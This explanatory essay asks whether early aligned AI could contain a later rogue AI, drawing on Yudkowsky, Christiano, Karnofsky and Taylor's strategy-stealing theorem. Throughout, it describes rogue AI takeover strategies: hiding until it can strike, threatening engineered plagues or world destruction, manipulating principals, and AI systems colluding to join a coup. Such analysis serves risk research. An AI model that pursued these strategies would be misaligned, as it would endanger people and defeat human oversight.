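# Could aligned AI that comes first hold off unaligned AI that comes later?

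## Why might a late rogue AI face a world too strong for it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The leading AI companies say they are trying to build it. Superintelligence is AI that would far surpass people at everything, including science and war. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of AI for two decades, says a superintelligence could do at least as much as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than people. Each scientist would do about two hundred years of thinking a week.

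An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its principals (the people, companies or governments it serves) intend. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) describes the aim as reasonable compliance, meaning that the system follows clear instructions exactly and otherwise follows their spirit as an ordinary person would read it. An AI aligned in this sense need not love humanity, and it may do vicious things for a vicious owner.

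A rogue AI is an unaligned AI that seeks power against the wishes of the people responsible for it, or with no one in control of it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to shut you down. But the usefulness of power isn't enough reason to seize it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He imagines an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of success, and if she succeeds she will spend her life on the run. Whether she tries depends on those odds, how much she likes her job, how much she minds stealing and how much she fears getting caught. An AI considering a takeover faces a similar calculation, and the odds are the part that the rest of the world can change.

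A rogue AI that appears before any other powerful AI faces only people, but one that appears years later may face aligned AI systems and their principals, who together already run much of the economy and have a head start in computing, wealth, technology and position.

### The argument for stopping everyone else

The claim that incumbents could hold off a late rogue AI is a reply to the argument that the leading developer has limited time to act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, notes that the chips for AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Ever weaker actors, with ever smaller shares of the world's computing, therefore become able to build AGI. He guesses that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He argues that it doesn't help if the leader holds back or builds something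 safe but weak, because a careless rival catches up some months later.

Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, not as a recommendation. He also thinks there is no gentle pivotal act, because any AI powerful enough to stop determined rivals would also be dangerous.

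The worry remains even if alignment works. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) supposes that every AGI obeys its owner and that nobody carries out a pivotal act. More and more people then own an AGI that can improve itself, until one owner orders theirs to hide, build factories in secret, get smarter and attack. The first to attack would probably win, and Herd likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, played once and with a growing number of players.

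A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that if one strike can permanently defeat everyone, the leading developer could have made that strike earlier, as its pivotal act. Herd agreed that the same abilities serve both purposes, but replied that decent people will hesitate longer than ruthless ones.

### The reply in five premises

The reply grants that AGI will become cheap and that somebody will build it badly. It denies that the badly built one gets its way. Spelled out, it needs all of the following:

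1. The early powerful AI systems are aligned, or at least most of them are.
2. Before AGI becomes cheap, those systems and their principals gain most of the world's computing and wealth, and take over most of the work of running and securing its infrastructure.
3. Their head start lasts. Latecomers don't catch up simply because AGI has become cheap.
4. The incumbents can turn the head start into defense, and they do so in time.
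5. No single attack cancels the advantage, whether through greater intelligence, a cheap weapon or a flaw that all the defenders share.

If the early systems only look aligned, they are the danger, and the late rogue hardly matters. Wealth also doesn't guarantee a strong defense. A company may own half the world's data centers and still run unpatched software on them, which is why some people, including the programmer Vitalik Buterin, emphasize defensive technology. Arguments that greater resources bring safety usually rely on the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI can do as well. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption.

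The law may also limit a defensive AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) observes that an AI that obeys its principals will presumably follow the laws that bind them. Those laws may forbid it to break into the servers where a rogue is running, so the "good AI" that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said would stop the bad kind might not be allowed to do so.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about a third. The premises probably aren't independent (a bigger lead is also more likely to last), so that estimate should be somewhat higher. If a premise is false, the reply no longer gives a reason to think the rogue AI would lose, but the rogue AI could still lose.

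### No takeover, no catastrophe, no ban

People who say that the world could handle a late rogue AI may mean different things. They may mean that it would never take lasting control of humanity's future, or that it would do no catastrophic damage. They may also mean that nobody needs to forbid AGI projects by force, because the world can cope with whatever those projects produce.

A rogue AI can fail to take over and still cause a catastrophe, because takeover requires beating the defenders nearly everywhere and keeping them beaten, while doing terrible harm may require getting through only once. Suppose a rogue controls a thousandth of the world's computing, and the incumbents find it and shut it down within a week. During that week it releases an engineered disease that kills 200 million people. The incumbents still hold the data centers, factories and armies afterwards, so the takeover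 has failed.

Barak holds that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and his first example is North Korea. Its government has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons, yet it rules nobody outside its borders. This is fair evidence that a dangerous actor can be contained by stronger ones, but weaker evidence that they can limit the damage it does. The same arsenal could destroy dozens of cities, and presumably it hasn't partly because the government wants to survive. A rogue AI might not care about surviving, or might expect to be shut down anyway.

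Biological weapons are a hard case even for people who favor the reply. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky says that defense against them does not balance attack, because not every person who tries to start a pandemic is matched by someone who can use the same published information to make a countermeasure.

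The claim that no ban is needed requires still stronger assumptions, because cheap AGI means repeated attempts. If each rogue had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and the odds never improved, a thousand rogues would have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. Someone who opposes a ban on these grounds has to believe either that the risk per rogue is far smaller than that or that it falls quickly as defenses improve. There are also many options short of a ban, such as compulsory safety tests.

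### Who has made the reply

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the most compact version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He argues that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and by showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It can also use up the "free energy" (in physics, energy available to do work) that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Christiano doesn't list what this covers here, but easily hacked computers, unclaimed profits and inventions not yet made are natural candidates. An AI can grow very fast if all of these are still available, but if others have already taken them, it has to compete for everything it gets.

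Christiano argues that developers train AI systems to do impressive work, and that this training weeds out systems that hide what they can do. He therefore expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with some exotic technology, slightly weaker ones will have shown their abilities and either killed people "in more boring ways" or pushed human research far ahead. He also objects on political grounds to a pivotal act that stops all other AI projects. The power to do that is also the power to dictate a new world order, and existing states would treat it as a threat to their existence.

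In the same list, Christiano still agrees with Yudkowsky that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. This is consistent with his argument above only if aligned systems of comparable power are operating outside the server farm.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed this idea into a story he calls "success without dignity", which he retells in the Wiblin and Harris interview. In the story, developers train AI systems of roughly human ability by approving or disapproving of their actions. With luck, the systems do what people meant, without any great breakthrough. The developers then set enormous numbers of copies to work on alignment, perhaps getting thousands of years' worth of research in a few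 months. Other copies work out how to tell which AI systems are dangerous and help persuade governments to act. By the time careless or malicious people have AI of this kind, sensible people with safe AI greatly outnumber them. Karnofsky compares this to the present, when there are plenty of evil people but the law-abiding majority mostly keeps them in check.

Karnofsky presents this as a serious possibility, not a forecast. He says that safe AI systems are not enough, and that people will probably need rules for using them to stop dangerous ones by force, so his story doesn't support doing without enforcement. The AI systems in his majority are also not all fully aligned. Some may cooperate only because they are too weak to do anything else, and would turn on people if they could coordinate. He credits the substance to Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, among others, so his agreement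 with Christiano adds little independent support.

A bolder version appeared in a comment on MIRI's essay. The commenter expects a world of competing AI firms, each made up of dozens to millions of AI agents. He or she compares a rogue firm to a cat food company that stops making cat food and attempts a military coup, hoping to own all the world's resources and make as much cat food as it likes. Rivals that stuck to new flavors and better marketing would take its customers. Governments and police, who specialize in preventing coups and start with more resources, would probably defeat it. A rogue AI firm would likewise face every other AI firm, as well as governments with their own AI.

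This argument is meant to work even if the early systems are not aligned, because property rights and competition would keep selfish AI systems in order, much as they do selfish people. It is more ambitious than Christiano's version and, on balance, less convincing. Other readers replied that the AI systems might be copies of a few scheming models that share the same goals, in which case the systems meant to stop a coup would join it. Others doubted that people would keep their property once their labor was worthless. The commenter agreed that AI systems could settle on property rights that exclude humans, but thought that outcome would be hard to reach by small steps from the present. The commenter also favors narrow measures against especially bad risks, such as biological ones, and so concedes that preventing a takeover does not prevent every catastrophe.

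### The case that one rogue is enough

On the opposing view, a sufficiently powerful AI would not need the resources that the incumbents have locked up. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI, given any reasonable channel to the outside world, could build its own means of overpowering everyone without relying on human infrastructure. His usual illustration is microscopic machinery that spreads unnoticed and then kills everybody at once. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to stay undetectable or make itself indispensable until it can strike decisively. It could prepare many approaches at once, and "only one of them needs to work for humanity to go extinct." MIRI compares the contest to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. It states that "if anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies," and calls for a worldwide halt to such work because oversight by the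 United States and a few allies would leave other builders free to continue.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the same claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but with a condition. In the passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, they say everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. They expect the first superintelligence built that way to be unaligned, so a late rogue would face no aligned incumbents. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the early systems are aligned, and MIRI's estimate of a more than 90 percent chance of extinction if governments do not intervene is not an estimate of the risk from a rogue that comes second. A Lawfare review of the book lists, among the unsettled questions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed and what will happen before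 the first superhuman AI is built.

In the comparison of armies, aligned incumbents may be the side with the modern one. Yudkowsky's deadline holds only if the world is still about as easy to destroy after two years of work by aligned AGI. Christiano expects those years to change that a great deal. Who is right depends partly on what weapons turn out to exist. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd summarizes, thinks a preemptive pivotal act is necessary if conflict between AI systems is decided by a technology that favors the attacker or the smarter side, and that somebody can develop and use cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this quite likely, and attackers will be looking for such a technology.

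Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that by the time the first superintelligence arrives, somewhat weaker AI systems will already have improved computer security and begun monitoring newer models, and rival projects will be close behind. But people who rely on powerful AI systems to restrain another one are also at risk from the systems doing the restraining. Those systems might join forces with the rogue, or each might separately stop obeying humans, and similar training methods would make it more likely that several of them go wrong together.

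## Does holding most resources guarantee most of the outcome?

Early aligned AI systems and their principals could hold 99 percent of the world's resources when a rogue AI appears with the other 1 percent, and still eventually lose their majority if the rogue AI's resources keep growing faster. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the two sides to investment funds, one of which doubles its money every year while the other triples it. Even if the doubling fund starts with 99 times as much, the tripling fund overtakes it in the twelfth year.

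The incumbents therefore need a reason to think the rogue can't outgrow them. The natural reason is that they can do whatever it does on 99 times the scale. The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a theorem about games, and Paul Christiano based the strategy-stealing assumption on it.

### A majority can copy a minority

In Taylor's model, players compete for a single prize. Each picks an action from the same list, and the rules divide the prize according to those actions and some fact about the world that the players may not know. In a gold rush, for example, the unknown fact might be which hill contains the gold. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to the whole prize. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players had swapped actions, they would have swapped shares too. Players can form coalitions, and each coalition has a policy, which is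 a plan for all its members that may include random choices.

Taylor's main theorem is about a coalition that knows the other side's policy. For any whole number k greater than 1, if such a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, it can find a policy that wins at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, wherever the gold is.

The proof is easiest to follow with 99 players against one, so that k is 100. Each of the 99 adopts the lone player's policy. If the lone player rolls dice to choose a hill, each of them rolls their own dice with the same odds. All 100 players then follow the same policy in a game that treats them alike, so they all expect the same share. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the majority expects 99/100. Guessing right about the gold gives the lone player no advantage, because the 99 have made the same guess.

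If the minority has several members, the majority splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority. Each group runs its own copy of the minority's whole plan, including how its members work together. The minority and these groups then have equal expected shares. Any leftover players can act however they like and may win some of the prize too, so the minority can expect at most 1/k of it. The majority can expect the rest.

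Because of those leftover players, a 60 percent majority can count on only half. With 100 players, the minority has 40 members, and the other 60 can form just one group of 40. The two groups of 40 expect equal shares, and the remaining 20 players might get nothing. The guarantee stays at one half until the majority reaches two thirds of the players, when it jumps to two thirds. For a majority above 90 percent, the guarantee is always less than one percentage point below the majority's share of the players.

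### When the majority loses

No policy can guarantee a 60 percent majority more than one half in every game. In one example, five players each choose red or blue. Those who pick the less popular color win, and each loser pays $1 into a pot that the winners split evenly. If two players agree to choose different colors, the other three lose money as a group, even if they confer and see what the two have chosen.

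Suppose the pair puts one player on red and one on blue. If all three members of the trio choose blue, the pair's red player collects $4 and its blue player pays $1, so the trio loses $3 to the pair. The trio does better to split, with two on blue and one on red. Each of the two red players then collects $1.50 and each of the three blue players pays $1, so the trio loses only 50 cents to the pair. The results are the same if the trio swaps red and blue.

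So a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game (one in which every gain is somebody else's loss). Two members of the trio could copy the pair and do as well as it does, but the third member then has no partner and pays the other four players. Taylor's theorem avoids this problem because nobody's share can fall below zero in the games it covers. The color game becomes one of those games if each player starts with $1 and the total of $5 is the prize. The trio then ends up with at most $2.50, half the prize.

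In other games the majority takes nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who chose the most popular number share the prize. A coalition of 51 can secretly agree to all pick the same random number, which will then be the most popular. Each outsider has one chance in a thousand of guessing it, so their combined expected share is less than a thousandth of the prize. Taylor proves that games like this exist for a majority of any size, so no policy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every game.

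This trick depends on 51 players keeping a secret, and Taylor notes that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. With the copying strategy, each copy has to coordinate only as many players as the minority does, so the majority doesn't have to be more united or more secretive than its opponent. That helps the incumbents, who would probably be many rival companies and governments.

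### The conditions behind the theorem

To copy the minority's strategy, the majority has to know what it is, and a rogue AI with 1 percent of the world's resources has good reason to hide its own. Even without secrecy, copying can fail, according to *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, because people may not understand the strategy or may understand it but be unable to carry it out. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, searches through vast numbers of possible continuations, which a person couldn't do in their head even if they knew exactly how the program worked. The incumbents have their own AI systems and data centers, so this second obstacle should be smaller for them than for unaided people.

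Symmetry is harder to achieve. A prospector can't profit from copying "dig here" if the neighbor is already digging there. Taylor suggests thinking of an action as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but leaves open how someone in a different situation would copy it. A surprise attack is especially hard to copy, because the rogue knows that the incumbents exist and roughly where their data centers are, while the incumbents can't plan a surprise attack on an enemy they don't know exists.

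The theorem also assumes that the prize stays the same size whatever the players do. A war that kills billions of people leaves less to divide, so a model with a fixed prize can't represent the catastrophes that people most fear from a rogue AI.

### From the theorem to the assumption

Christiano (2019) argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that Taylor's argument applies to the real future only if people can gain flexible influence as well as an unaligned AI with similar resources can. Flexible influence means resources and power that can later be used for many different goals. People need this flexibility because humanity doesn't yet know what it wants in the long run, whereas an AI whose only goal is making paperclips can start at once.

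The name comes from a proof technique in game theory. To show that the second player in certain games has no guaranteed way to win, mathematicians point out that the first player could use the same strategy. Christiano imagines an aligned AI using whatever methods a rogue AI used to find its strategy. As in the proof, this doesn't involve watching the opponent and copying its moves. If it works, the incumbents don't need to know the rogue's policy, provided their AI is about as good at strategy as the rogue.

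Christiano gives several reasons for taking the assumption seriously. He thinks present decisions barely affect the total resources available in the long run, which depend mostly on distant stars. Colonizing space a few decades earlier would add little, because astronomical change takes billions of years. So, leaving aside extinction, the contest is mainly over whose preferences carry weight, and that depends largely on which people or machines control resources. An aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does and deposit it in a different bank account.

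This reasoning works only because agents with very different final goals share many intermediate goals. Taylor's earlier post *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* quotes Christiano's point about AI control in general that, without shared intermediate goals, there would be no common scale for comparing how well two agents pursue different values.

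Some strategies depend on having allies, such as trading only with people who share your values. A majority can copy these from a minority, but not the reverse. Other strategies exploit the details of an institution. For example, a parliament might have obscure rules that favor one faction. The other factions can't copy a maneuver that relies on those rules, so they can only replace the parliament. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He offers it as a plausible default to abandon if enough exceptions turn up, and he lists eleven possible ones.

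### Influence that ends up serving other values

The failure Christiano considers most important is misalignment. If every very smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who loves paperclips and useless to everyone else. The first premise of the case for the incumbents is that this problem does not arise.

Institutions can go wrong in a similar way. Large organizations may work better when they pursue goals that are easy to measure, and if so, those goals gain influence whether or not anyone wants them to. Christiano thinks this is a real problem but a smaller one, because institutions are still weak compared with the people in them. For example, a company with 10,000 employees uses most of its power to pay wages and dividends. Values also drift from one generation to the next, which he says is the main way strategy-stealing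 has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with firm views about the future had no good way to impose them on the twenty-first century. Christiano worries much less about this. His main reason is that his own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to later ones, and he is inclined to do the same for the next.

People could lose influence in any of these ways with or without a rogue AI, and none gives a late rogue AI an obvious way to beat established aligned systems. The greater danger to those systems comes from strategies that suit a rogue AI but that nobody who cares about people could use.

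### Threats to destroy everything

Christiano uses an example like the following to show how bargaining can favor a minority. Suppose one group holds 99 percent of the world's resources and another holds 1 percent, and the smaller group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The larger group could make the same threat, but it would be risking 99 percent to gain the last 1. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal.

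The majority's decision depends on how likely the minority is to carry out the threat. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50 percent. If it refuses, it keeps 99 percent or nothing, so giving in leaves it with more on average when the chance of destruction is above about 49.5 percent. Smaller demands are harder to refuse. If the minority asks for a tenth of the world in total, giving in is better on average once the chance of destruction passes about 9 percent. But giving in also shows every later rogue that threats work. The majority might try to commit itself never to give in, which helps only if a rogue believes the commitment and cares about the consequences.

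The rogue must also be able to destroy the world, or most of what people value in it. We can't determine from game theory whether a minor actor could get such a weapon. If one could, holding most resources would offer the majority little protection, because the threat is just as bad for someone who holds 99.9 percent of them. A rogue without the weapon could still bluff, and the incumbents may have trouble telling whether the threat is real.

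A related worry is that an agent that cares little whether the world survives can take risks that others won't. Christiano expects this to matter less, since he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied in the comments that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and might build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

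Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a minority can also profit by free-riding when the total isn't fixed. Everybody benefits from measures that make extinction less likely, but a small group has less reason than a large one to fund them. A rogue could spend everything it has on growth while the incumbents fund the world's defenses against pandemics and asteroids.

### Humans as a weak point

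An aligned AI has to keep people alive, both because they want to live and because it needs them to work out what they want and tell it. An AI whose only goal is paperclips doesn't have to keep anyone alive, and it could threaten its opponents with an engineered plague or the ruin of the ecosystems that feed them. Christiano notes that the unaligned AI may also be vulnerable, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure that could prove more fragile than an ecosystem.

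Christiano thinks the underlying difficulty is that "do what this person wants" is a simple goal only while the person is there to ask. In an extreme case, the AI could put people into cold storage and revive them when the danger had passed. He thinks this could work, but that most people would hate it and that it almost certainly won't be necessary. Without some such protection, a plague could kill everyone the incumbents' AI systems served, even if those systems kept every factory and computer.

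An attacker could also manipulate the person instead of killing them. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, anyone who can manipulate the owner can steer the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thinks they would resist this more than physical isolation, because most people are happy to avoid dangerous germs but would not want to limit their contact with each other.

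Persuasion can also favor some values over others. It might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtler view of what matters. Those who hold the simple view can then gain followers by preaching in a way that those who hold the subtler one can't. Christiano, who credits Dai with pressing this point, ranks it above human fragility because it applies even before AI becomes powerful. He endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, but if a computer searched through every possible argument until it found one that could convince anybody, he wouldn't take people's agreement as a sign that the argument was right.

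Persuasion might take a late rogue AI fewer resources than any other route. It could try to convince a few heads of government or of companies to hand over resources, and an AI that obeys its principals might go along with the transfer. The incumbents' AI systems could warn their principals. Whether a warning is enough depends on how persuasive true arguments are compared with manipulative ones, and nobody knows how that changes when both come from machines far more persuasive than any human.

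### Smaller leaks

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose the rogue puts all of its 1 percent of resources into gaining long-term influence, while everyone else puts in a tenth of their 99 percent. The rogue then supplies about 9 percent of the total effort and might end up with roughly that share of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, some of which a majority could win back, for example by taxing savings. The majority could lose more influence through scruples about how to get rich than through saving less. If those scruples are strong, he thinks the assumption probably fails unless the majority agrees to crush anyone who lacks them.

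Christiano also lists the possibility that AI systems with simple, explicit goals might coordinate more easily than people do by merging their aims, though he thinks lotteries and agreements to divide the proceeds would let human groups cooperate well enough. He also mentions that many civilizations like ours might exist inside computer simulations, which could change what influence means in ways he doesn't claim to understand.

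### Can an obedient AI plan for the long term?

Dai's main objection is that the aligned AI Christiano hopes to build will do worse than a rogue AI if it respects its user's mistakes. Christiano wants AI that accepts correction and serves its user's short-term preferences, because an AI that pursued its own idea of the user's ultimate values might refuse to stop when told to. A rogue AI plans for the long term with superhuman skill. Dai expects that one of the user's mistakes will be failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it.

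Christiano answered that short-term preferences can be broad. He had in mind a user who tells an AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, or to gather influence that will be useful later, rather than one who tells it to start a car company because they have heard that cars are profitable. Given the broader instruction, the AI could look for a strategy that serves many long-term goals, get into a good position, and ask the user afterwards what to do with it.

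Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody. He suspected that Christiano was using the term narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow systems were steps in training. The AI people eventually used would learn from the judgments of an even smarter AI, which would know as much as any unaligned system about which resources were worth having. He said that the preferences that counted were those the user would have on reflection. He later conceded that one of his older posts had used "narrow" in the way Dai described. Another participant, Issa Rice, counted six senses in which a preference might be short or long.

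Dai then asked what would happen if the user didn't realize that some resource was valuable. He compared the user to a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is taking better positions, but can respond only by handing every decision to another program that plays to win. Christiano thought a general understanding would be enough, because a user who expects the resources that rivals are gathering to be more useful wants the AI to gather them too. He said he was short of time, and the exchange ended without agreement.

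Christiano's answer is reasonable but incomplete. An owner doesn't have to understand a strategy to want its results, but the chess example shows that to keep up with a superhuman strategist, people would have to give their AI very open-ended instructions and let it act on plans they couldn't check. They would then be relying on its alignment when they were least able to correct it. An AI that is safe only because people approve each step might be fine for running a power grid but still lose a long contest against a rogue AI.

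### What the theorem adds to the incumbents' case

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on, as long as people also study the ways it fails. Dai observed that this makes it more a goal than an assumption, and one worth pursuing only if it isn't too hard to reach. If it is too hard, he thought, it would make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to stop anyone from building unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to prevent this together. Seeking such an advantage is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act.

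Christiano notes, however, that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. In his summary of Christiano's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah likewise wrote that people with 99 percent of the resources could do better than their proportional share by working together to shut down unaligned systems. He thought they would very likely keep their 99 percent if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other. He was less sure how the world would get into that position, because he usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway. He could see it happening if people had mostly solved alignment and somebody then built an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice, which is the situation of a late rogue.

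Stopping a rogue AI is often easier than matching it, just as police can stop a fraud without understanding it well enough to commit it. Incumbents can also prevent a rogue from using some strategies that they can't copy, if they act before it has a plague to threaten them with. But they have to find the rogue, agree to act and have the legal authority to do so.

The theorem shows only that a small rogue need not win just because it happens to hold the right beliefs about an uncertain world or because the majority is divided. Anyone who expects the rogue to win has to name something it can do that the incumbents can't match or prevent. Plausible candidates include hiding, threatening people and attacking them directly, and the theorem gives no reason to think the incumbents would survive any of these.

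Its guarantee also applies only to the average outcome. An expected share of 99 percent could mean that the rogue keeps 1 percent forever, which people could live with, or that it has a one in a hundred chance of taking everything. If twenty such rogues appeared one after another, each with that chance, the incumbents would have about an 82 percent chance of surviving them all.

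## How big would the head start be once AGI is cheap?

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and within two years the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If AGI gets cheaper in the same way, people with modest budgets will eventually be able to build it. How far behind the leaders they would be depends on what the leaders have done in the meantime.

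### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falling training costs to better chips, which deliver more computing per dollar, and better algorithms, which need less computing to reach the same performance. In the paper's model, a developer who invests i dollars gets f_h(i) units of computing, which yield performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve every year.

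The improvement makes any given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The improvement also gets better performance from any given budget, which they call the performance effect. This helps the people with the largest budgets too.

Suppose a big AI company, an ordinary business and a hobbyist each spend a constant amount on AI every year, and a dangerous skill appears once performance crosses some threshold. The AI company crosses it first, the business some years later and the hobbyist later still. By the time the hobbyist has the skill, the AI company is well past the threshold and may have found other skills that nobody else has.

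The gap can still close if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on them. If the abilities that matter in a fight between AI systems have a similar ceiling, latecomers will reach it too, and the leaders will have more copies but not better ones. But in a direct contest such as high-speed trading, a slight edge can be worth a lot.

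The model also assumes that everybody benefits equally from new algorithms, which has become less true. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy widens the gap, while publishing or stealing a finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) narrows it suddenly, because whoever gets them can skip the training.

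### A worked example

A newcomer's share of the world's computing power when it could first afford AGI depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet, but we can see which ones matter.

Suppose the first AGI takes six months to train on a million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That is about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, so the training run would cost about $9 billion.

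Suppose also that the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at that point. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so this is roughly what another year of growth would give. Suppose costs keep falling at the past rates that Pilz and colleagues report. Better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months (a figure for image recognition), and the price of computing halved every two years. Together, these rates cut the cost each year to between a third and a quarter of what it was the year before. Finally, suppose the world's computing grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and the leaders keep their share of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity has grown at that rate since 2024.

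| Years after the first AGI | Cost of training an equally good one | H100-equivalents needed for six months | Share of the world's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9 billion | 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 1 | $2.5 billion | 400,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | $690 million | 160,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | $190 million | 63,000 | 0.008% |
| 5 | $15 million | 10,000 | 0.0002% |

A newcomer with $15 million has to wait five years to train its AGI, and by then it has 0.0002 percent of the world's computing. A thousand such newcomers would together have 0.2 percent. Leaders who still put 2 percent of the world's computing into a training run would be using about 100 times as many chips as they did five years earlier, with algorithms about 100 times as efficient. Returns usually diminish, so nobody knows how much smarter that would make their AI.

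The world's computing may not keep growing 2.5 times a year for five years. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts past growth even higher, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of everything the world produces, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep up their pace for long unless AI transforms the economy. The incumbents would still have an enormous lead if growth slowed. If the world's computing grew by only half each year, the newcomer would have about one part in 39,000 after five years, and if it didn't grow at all, one part in 5,000.

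The assumption that the newcomer can only just afford AGI matters more. A company that already owned 3 percent of the world's chips could also build an unaligned AGI in year five, through carelessness or bad luck, and that AI might start with thousands of times more computing power than the newcomer in the table. A newcomer could also appear much earlier by downloading or stealing a finished model. That newcomer would need only enough chips to run the model, and the incumbents might have had a few months to prepare instead of five years.

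### Who has the computing now

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners.

The companies that build the most advanced AI often rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, or about 6 million in total. Because chips take weeks or months to install, perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by then, so the five leading developers probably used less than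 half of the working supply.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing seems to be rising. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two companies together started with 20 percent and both trends continued, they would have about 80 percent within five years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

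If these companies' AI turns out to be aligned, the computing part of the reply's second premise could be met fairly soon. The premise also requires aligned AI to do most of the work of running and securing the world's infrastructure, and chip counts are little help in judging whether that will happen.

### Owning chips and having them free for defense

Very little of this computing is held in reserve to counter a rogue AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the big owners' chip use into renting chips to customers, supplying their own AI labs, and running products, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts estimated that Meta used about half of its AI computing for recommendations and advertising in mid-2025.

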